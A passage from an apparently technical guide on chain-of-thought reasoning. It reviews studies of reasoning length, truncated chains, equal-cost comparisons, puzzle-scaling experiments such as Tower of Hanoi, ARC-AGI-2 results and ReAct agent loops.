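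Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion, arguing that as answers become more varied, they can include the right one by luck before they spread too widely. Their mathematical model shows only that this could happen, and an extra five points of accuracy is useful whatever its cause. Their method also forces the model to continue when it would otherwise stop, whereas raising a limit still lets it finish early. The fall at 16,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a generous limit.

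### Long chains as a cause or a symptom of errors

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) let R1 determine how long it reasoned. They sampled 50 chains of thought for each of 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, and average accuracy across all the problems followed the same pattern. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded on numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve, regardless of chain length. Between those sizes, accuracy again peaked at a middle chain length.

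Comparing chains for the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but it doesn't show that length caused the errors. A chain that starts badly may run long because the model keeps trying to recover, and stopping it sooner would not produce the right answer. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this explanation for some failures. In others, R1 found the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking, and ended with a different one. They warn against taking their results as evidence against test-time scaling, since a hard problem may still need a long chain.

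A solution's length can help identify correct answers even if length does not itself cause errors. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that picking the shortest of several solutions matched or beat self-consistency on hard benchmarks. It also used less compute, because the program can stop all the other chains when the first one finishes.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find cases where longer reasoning hurts performance. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements or code, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. The team tested the effect of length by asking for different amounts of reasoning, and by ranking five replies generated without such a request by length.

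When researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% with code distractors. Because the researchers prompted the extra reasoning, it probably caused the errors. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest, but it didn't fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Confusion may therefore have caused the long replies. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the mathematical version. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy for the models tested.

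These tasks resemble cases where a search tool returns pages that have little to do with the question. Gema and colleagues found that models tried to use everything in the prompt, which is another reason to remove irrelevant material. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading features of the data, and adding worked examples largely corrected this.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after every step of their reasoning about images and made them answer. Stopping each reasoning chain at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. This figure is an upper limit on the gain from stopping early, because the method requires knowing the correct answer and, since it can pick any moment in a chain, also benefits from lucky guesses. Practical rules for stopping early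 shortened the chains considerably but did not prevent models from abandoning correct answers.

### Reasoning cut off partway

A token limit can also end a chain before the model reaches an answer. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four models normally used on AIME problems, then limited them to 10% to 70% of that number. They did the same for prompts that asked for an answer with no reasoning.

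| Model | Share of usual tokens | Cut-off chain of thought | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | 83% | lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 17% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10% | 0% | higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% | 0% | higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 7% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 17% | 53% |

Grok reached 97% with 70% of its usual tokens. Gemini scored 43% with 30% of its usual tokens when it reasoned in code, compared with 0% when it reasoned in plain-language comments.

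Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete chains mislead models, but a simpler explanation is that many of the replies contained no answer. The paper describes no step that asks the model for an answer after its reasoning is cut off, so a model that was reasoning correctly would still score zero if it ran out of tokens. The percentages also don't show how long the chains were. If Grok normally writes very long chains, a tenth of one may be enough to solve the problem.

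Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separated finished chains from unfinished ones. They ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with its reasoning mode on and off, under the same limit on total output. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 56.9% with reasoning on and 93.1% with it off. Only 37.4% of the replies in reasoning mode finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished replies, 31.8% were right, counting any answer a script could recover from the text. The overall score is the weighted average:

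0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

Finished chains probably came from easier questions, so a higher limit would not raise accuracy across all questions to 99%. But reasoning mode caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens, using 744 on average, compared with 153 when reasoning was off. Because 153 tokens is enough for a few written steps, this compares long chains with short ones more than it tests direct answering. Larger Qwen models wrote longer chains and needed higher limits. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model still scored 10.5 points lower with reasoning on than with it off.

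Cutting a model's reasoning short does much less harm if the model is then prompted for an answer. Marjanović and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning at a set limit and added "The answer is", which let them cut the output on GSM8K by nearly half without a substantial loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from removing only the last segment of each chain. This saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, while removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered it by 8.6 points. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training models to answer from partial chains also reduced the losses from cutting them short.

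Anyone who sets a token limit should reserve some tokens for the answer and count how many replies reach the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends checking this count before trusting any score. If many replies were cut short, the test needs a higher limit to measure how well the model reasons.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that uses 40 chains should beat one that uses a single chain, so the fair baseline is the best simple method with the same compute. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 85.8% when answering directly, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with self-consistency. They say voting made up for the harm done by the written steps, but direct answering got only one attempt, so the compute budgets were unequal.

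Ghosal and colleagues compared the two methods at the same budget of about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, enough for about 41 chains of 385 tokens each. Their smallest model scored 70.3% when "Wait" extended one chain and about 92% when it voted over many chains. Voting was clearly the better use of tokens for this model, but the comparison is less informative about models trained to use long chains, because repeated "Wait" commands are a poor way to extend reasoning. Longer chains and voting can also work together, as they did for R1-Zero on the AIME.

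When methods are compared at equal budget, the budget has to include every call. Suppose a method samples five chains of 1,000 tokens each and a verifier spends 200 tokens on each chain. The total is 6,000 tokens, so the baseline should be a vote among six 1,000-token chains, or a single chain of up to 6,000 tokens if the model can use them. If the verifier is a larger model, matching dollars is fairer than matching tokens. Delay needs a separate comparison, because six chains can run in parallel in about the time the longest one takes.

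The strongest baseline for extra reasoning or sampling may be a different model. Benchmark results in Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* show that a small GPT-5.6 model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort. OpenAI reports that, with the same scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort beat the older GPT-5.5 at high effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agentic work. A team about to pay for 40 samples from an old model should first try one answer from a newer model.

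### Models that set their own length

The best reasoning length varies from question to question, so a fixed token limit wastes tokens on easy questions and may cut off hard ones. Models don't always set a suitable length either. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

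Developers can train a model to adjust. Raschka describes how Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a cost for every token that depended on the requested effort. The company has not published the formula, but the reward probably resembles

reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not − (cost per token × number of tokens).

Suppose the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.1 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. Using another 2,000 tokens is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points at low effort, or 2 points at high effort. The model can learn to stop early on easy questions in both settings, because extra tokens add almost nothing to its chance of being right.

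*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model trained to choose whether to reason. It skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and reasoned more often on the harder AIME. At every level of difficulty in MATH-500, it outperformed the original model, which either always reasoned or never did. Its answers without reasoning were also more accurate than its answers with reasoning, but this is weaker evidence that the training helped, because it would be expected if the model skipped reasoning on the easy questions.

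Commercial models now work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. At low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, at the default "high" it almost always reasons, and at "max" it always does, with no constraint on depth. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject requests for a fixed reasoning budget. Neither page includes measurements of how well the models choose. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from its extra tokens in Kelly and colleagues' tests, which shows that a model can still choose poorly.

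The top settings may also do different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* explains that "Max" lets the model spend longer on one problem, while "Ultra" runs several agents on different parts of a task. Neither is a majority vote, so a user who wants self-consistency still has to send the same question several times and find the most common answer. The OpenAI employee quoted there recommends starting at a low level and raising it only when needed. To check whether a higher level is needed, a user can run a sample of real questions at two levels and compare accuracy, cost and the number of replies cut short.

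## Testing the gain on harder and unfamiliar problems

A benchmark score shows how much a chain of thought helps on problems like those in the benchmark, but the gain may not carry over to longer or differently built problems. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, warns that some gains may come from the structure of particular benchmarks rather than a more general ability to reason.

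Some researchers think a model has learned what solutions look like, so its steps work on problems close to its training data and fail elsewhere, however fluent they are. They often cite the drops in accuracy that Mirzadeh and colleagues found after adding irrelevant clauses to word problems. Others think the model has learned procedures that apply to new problems, and that it fails on long ones mainly because small errors accumulate. Both views predict that accuracy falls as problems get longer, but their predictions differ for short, unfamiliar problems and for long problems made of familiar steps.

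### Worked examples with invalid steps

If a model learns how to reason from the worked examples in its prompt, invalid reasoning in those examples should eliminate the gain. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by rewriting eight examples for GSM8K. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one still uses the numbers in the question and reaches 39, but it subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

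In other versions, the team put the valid steps in the wrong order, or replaced them with steps about different people and numbers. These are the accuracies on 800 GSM8K problems, in per cent:

| Worked examples | text-davinci-002 | PaLM | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 37.0 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 31.8 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
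| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 24.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid reasoning achieved over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. Text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with invalid examples and 48.5% with valid ones, a ratio of 81%. But it scored 15.4% without any reasoning steps, so the invalid examples kept 24.1 of the 33.1 points gained with valid ones, or 73%.

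When text-davinci-002 got a problem right after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always valid, so it followed the examples' format but not their logic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly draw out an ability the model gained in its initial training. The result is good evidence that the model learned little about reasoning from the prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the model's own steps were empty imitation, because a model that merely copied the prompt would have written invalid steps too.

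The effect of bad examples also depended on the model. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on chains of thought for similar tasks, performed just as well even when the steps in the examples were for a different problem. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which scored 79.2% and 89.5% on GSM8K with them. Cheng and colleagues later found that the content of examples also made little difference to recent open-weight models.

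### Planning puzzles and small models

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. Stechly and colleagues used it in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) to test whether a method shown in the prompt carries over to larger problems. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, a chain of thought helped only when the examples closely matched the test problems, and the gain shrank quickly once the problems became more complex than the examples. This would be expected if the model were imitating the examples, because the rules for moving a block don't change with the number of blocks. But the result concerns few-shot prompting, not models trained to write long chains of their own.

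The same group trained small models to find paths through mazes for *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Some models learned from the steps of a search algorithm, and others from steps that belonged to a different maze. The models trained on mismatched steps still did well, so training on steps can raise accuracy even when the steps have nothing to do with the problem. The reason may be partly the same as why dots helped the models trained by Pfau and colleagues. This result doesn't show that the steps of a large reasoning model are equally irrelevant to its answers.

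Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on transformations of letter strings. They then changed the task, problem length, or format, one at a time. The models did well on problems like those in training but failed when any of the three changed, sometimes after writing plausible steps.

With a small model, experimenters can have a complete record of the training data, which no commercial model provides, so they can be certain which problems are new. Such experiments can show that ordinary training sometimes produces fluent steps with no general method behind them, but not how often this happens in a model trained on far more varied text.

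How long the small model was trained also matters. Pan and colleagues describe experiments on reasoning without written steps in which small transformers first memorised their training data and only much later switched to a general method. The switch came sooner when the data contained more facts that followed from other facts. Testing the same design before and after the switch would support opposite conclusions about it. Results also vary between models. Irrelevant examples eliminated text-davinci-002's entire gain but did not affect Flan-PaLM. The failures that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore best treated as predictions to check on the large model someone intends to use.

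### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large models directly. They used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzle grows:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
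- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld.

The team at Apple compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. They analysed 25 replies for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

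| Puzzle | Shortest solution for size *n* | Where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 pieces of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Depends on the boat as well | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in proportion to *n* | 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped most on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although most were well below the token limit.

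When Shojaee and colleagues added a solving algorithm to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them. The evidence for this is better in Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. The Checkers Jumping algorithm is a backtracking search that tries moves until something works, so a model following it still has to search.

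A sudden collapse can come from a steady rate of small errors. Suppose a model that answers directly gets each move right 99% of the time, and a chain of thought raises this to 99.9%. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
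| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 24 |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 60 |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% | 59 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0% | 13% | 13 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The chain of thought removes nine-tenths of the errors in every row, yet the measured gain rises from 6 points to 60 and then disappears. Someone who tested only 3 disks or only 13 would conclude that reasoning is nearly useless. Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges much like those in this table, except that they found reasoning slightly worse on the easiest puzzles.

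But a constant error rate does not explain everything they found. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half the runs failed by move 45 at a constant rate, only about 62% of five-disk solutions would be perfect, but Claude was nearly perfect at that size. It also went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10. In River Crossing, the models failed within a few moves, too early for accumulated error to be a likely cause. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles are rarer in training data, which favours the imitation reading.

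### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment confused reasoning with writing out long lists. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. Models also sometimes stopped deliberately, writing that the pattern continues and the full list would be too long.

The first point holds for the largest puzzles but cannot explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves needs only 2,500 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models inaccurately estimate how much they can write. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first illegal move comes long before the end of the list. An attempt to shorten the answer would not by itself explain an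 illegal move at step 45.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could produce the right algorithm, but they may have recalled it, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing a program also doesn't test whether a model can carry out the algorithm in text, which is why Shojaee and colleagues rejected tools. Running the program is enough for someone who only needs the moves.

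The objection to River Crossing was decisive. A boat that holds three people cannot carry six or more pairs across under these rules, and the original experiment counted every failure on those impossible puzzles against the models. The revised paper omits them and argues that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case.

### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For River Crossing, they used only solvable versions. With a four-person boat, the model reliably took 100 pairs across. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, including on the three-pair puzzle that earlier models had failed to solve. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat.

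The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back without separating anyone from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. But if there are five pairs and the boat holds three people, few routes are valid and the solver has to find one.

On Tower of Hanoi, however, the model still failed with about eight or more disks, even though the team kept each reply short by asking for only a few moves at a time and passing the resulting position to the next prompt. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. These failures are the best evidence that output length alone did not cause the original ones.

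Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and succeeded. They split a puzzle of over a million moves into single moves, each with its own model call that received just the information needed for that move. They sampled answers until one led the runner-up by *k* votes, and discarded replies with warning signs such as a broken format. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

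1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so a 20-disk puzzle has a 34% chance of a perfect solution. With *k* = 4, the chance is 99%. Small models without reasoning training could not solve the puzzle in one long output, but they could do it one move at a time if a program kept track of the position and corrected occasional slips. The method supplies the division into steps, so the result shows how well the models carry out a plan, not whether they can find one.

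Voting works in Tower of Hanoi because errors are rare at every move. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a different pattern in Checkers Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt, allowed no tools and ran GPT-5.2 at low effort 50 times at each puzzle size. Their method, LEAD, also votes on each move, but when the votes disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from the current and previous positions. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle.

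| Pieces of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| One move per call | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One move per call, with voting | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With voting alone, the model solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces of each colour and none with 15. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting then confirms the mistake. The hard moves differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Neither reading predicted this. The model can apply a stated strategy for hundreds of moves, more than imitation of familiar solutions would suggest, but it consistently fails on certain moves, and more repetition will not fix that.

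Stronger models still fail on some large puzzles when they have to solve them in one reply. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, and nearly every model failed on every level of Sudoku. GPT-5 Pro, however, solved logical formulas up to the sixth level.

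Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop points to shallow rules of thumb. But they also give the formula behind the disk table above, in which a constant error rate produces an abrupt drop. They did not raise the token limit for harder puzzles, so some failures may be unfinished answers. Their example solution to a water-pouring puzzle also stops one pour short of the goal, which shows why it helps to check the answer key by program as well as the replies.

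### Puzzles with new rules

ARC-AGI-2 tests how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, whereas larger versions of a known puzzle mainly test endurance. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, so a memorised solution should be of little use.

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark of the same name. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figures in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

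This refutes any claim that language models cannot infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Someone who holds the imitation reading can reply that the grid format had been public since 2019, when Chollet introduced the first version of the test. After enough practice on similar grids, a model may be able to treat a new task as a combination of familiar parts. That would still be useful generalisation, but it would be little evidence that the model could solve a problem in a format nobody has practised. A high score on grids is also no evidence that a model can carry out a thousand moves without a mistake.

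The rise also doesn't show how much a chain of thought contributes. GPT-6 Astra solved 55% of these puzzles when it answered directly, without written steps. If GPT-6.2 Astra does about as well without them, written steps account for about 41 points of its score, and better unwritten reasoning accounts for much of the rest.

### Designing a test for harder problems

Suppose a company has tested a model on delivery schedules with 10 stops and wants to use it for 40. A fair test would include schedules with 10, 20, 40 and 80 stops, with the same model, prompt, tools and scoring throughout. The company should also run a baseline at every size, which would be direct answering, or the lowest effort level if the model always reasons. The gain at 10 stops may be very different from the gain at 40, as the disk table shows.

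A conventional solver should confirm that each scheduling problem has a solution before any model is tested on it. A few impossible problems are worth including, but they should be scored separately, with "no valid schedule exists" as the right answer. The solver can also record features other than size, such as how many valid schedules each problem has. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how hard a puzzle is to learn depends on how fast solutions grow, but also on how local each move's effect is and how many moves are available.

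The output limit has to grow with the problem. If each stop takes 30 tokens to write down, 80 stops need 2,400 tokens for the answer alone, and the reasoning may need many times more. The results should list wrong schedules, unfinished replies and unreadable formats separately. Shojaee and colleagues removed replies that ignored the requested format, which suits a study of reasoning, but a company that has to deal with those replies should count them as failures.

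To test unfamiliar structure separately from size, the company could keep 20 stops and add a rule that none of the earlier schedules contained, such as one that bars a driver from visiting two particular customers on the same day. If accuracy falls, changing only the wording of an old rule would help show whether the new rule or the new text caused the drop.

Each setting also needs enough runs, because at 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and 25 in a row with one of up to 11%. The position of the first mistake suggests what to change. If mistakes are scattered at random, the company should split the task into shorter pieces and use voting. If the model keeps failing at the same point, voting won't help, and the company should try another model or give that part of the schedule to the solver.

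## Building a loop of reasoning, action and observation

An agentic loop can supply facts that the model doesn't know and show whether a command worked, which a chain of thought can't do. But a misleading result can also send the model in the wrong direction, and the loop's score depends on many parts, including its tools, memory and stopping rule.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave PaLM 540B worked examples in which written reasoning alternates with actions and their results. They call each piece of reasoning a thought and each result an observation. For questions about facts, the loop works like this:

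```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]: return answer
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return "no answer"
```

The context holds the loop's entire state, and each step adds a thought, an action and an observation to it. The loop runs until the model ends it or the limit is reached.

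The model has two other actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given title, or five similar titles if no such page exists. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase. Yao and colleagues kept these tools weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

In one worked example, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into.

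| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | This doesn't cover the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two distinct land regions |
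| 4 | The region in the United States is the right one | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This is the range in the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The search in step 3 fails because the title is ambiguous, and the next thought resolves the ambiguity by choosing the American region. If the searches had been fixed in advance, the process would have stopped there. The researchers wrote this trajectory by hand for the prompt, so it shows the behaviour they wanted from PaLM, not an actual run.

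### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. These are PaLM 540B's scores, in per cent:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
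| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency with 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on FEVER but 2 points lower on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA difference is too small to mean much. In an appendix, ReAct scores 29.4% with the same model on a random subset of 500 HotpotQA questions, which equals the chain-of-thought score in the main results.

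The interactive tasks gave clearer results. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the model has to find objects and, for example, heat or clean them. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of the 134 tasks, the best prompt with actions alone completed 45%, and an earlier system trained on expert demonstrations completed 37%. Picking the best prompt by its test score inflates every method's result. Across all six prompts, ReAct completed an average of 57%, and its relative gain over actions alone averaged 62%, so actions alone must have averaged about 35%. On WebShop, where the model has to buy a product matching a customer's description, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for expert humans.

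The team read 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method to see why the loop didn't help on HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's. A common reasoning error was to repeat the same thought and action until the steps ran out.

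Each method failed on roughly 70% of the questions, so invented material accounted for chain-of-thought failures on about 40% of all questions, while reasoning errors and poor searches together accounted for ReAct failures on about 51%. The loop replaced one kind of error with another, which explains why combining the methods worked best, since the model could fall back on its own knowledge when searching failed, or search when its own answers disagreed. Looking up the text is more valuable for FEVER, where a small detail can make a claim true or false. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the model can't succeed without acting.

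### Which part produces the gain

The HotpotQA and FEVER scores roughly separate the effect of thoughts from the effect of tools. Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about 2 points on both benchmarks. Adding tools to a chain of thought lowered the HotpotQA score by 2 points and raised the FEVER score by 4.6. Using extra compute to sample 21 chains without tools beat a single ReAct run by 6 points on HotpotQA, but did about as well as ReAct on FEVER.

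The content of the thoughts also mattered in ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues wrote prompts whose thoughts stated only the current goal and subgoal, and left out where an object was likely to be and whether a subgoal was finished. The best such prompt completed 53% of tasks, compared with 71% for the best ReAct prompt.

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the two worked examples in ALFWorld prompts and reached a different conclusion. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

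| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts placed before the first action | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts with no information about the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from a different kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from a different kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

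The three GPT models did better when the examples gave all the reasoning before any actions, so their success did not come from alternating the two. They also did about as well, or better, with empty thoughts. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded because the examples were similar to the task, and that they were retrieving a pattern from the prompt instead of reasoning.

The evidence on thoughts doesn't uniformly support that conclusion. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30.0% with empty thoughts, a drop of about three standard errors even with only 60 tasks. None of the variants removed thoughts altogether, so the experiment doesn't repeat Yao and colleagues' comparison with actions alone.

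The large drop with mismatched examples is much harder to dismiss, though part of it may come from missing commands. For heating tasks, both examples showed how to put an object somewhere, which doesn't require heating anything. But GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object in a place and the task was to put two there, which needs no new command. Example trajectories for an older model should therefore closely match the task.

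Later models need fewer such demonstrations, and recent experiments mostly change the scaffold around the thoughts. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added two checks to a ReAct loop. A critic model can block an action before it runs. A second model, the context manager, rewrites a summary of established facts after each action and can reject a final answer that those facts don't support. The benchmarks were 165 GAIA questions that need research and tools, and SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes real software bugs. The last three columns give the change in points from plain ReAct.

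| Benchmark and main model | ReAct | Critic only | Context manager only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | +0.7 | +4.9 | +6.5 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | +1.2 | +4.4 | +4.2 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0% | +6.6 | −3.5 | +7.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | +2.4 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

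The checks helped the weakest model most and made no clear difference to the strongest. They require extra model calls at nearly every step, so some of the gain may come from the additional compute. All three main models date from 2025, so a team using a stronger model from late 2026 should test whether the checks still help before paying for them.

### Searching over alternative steps

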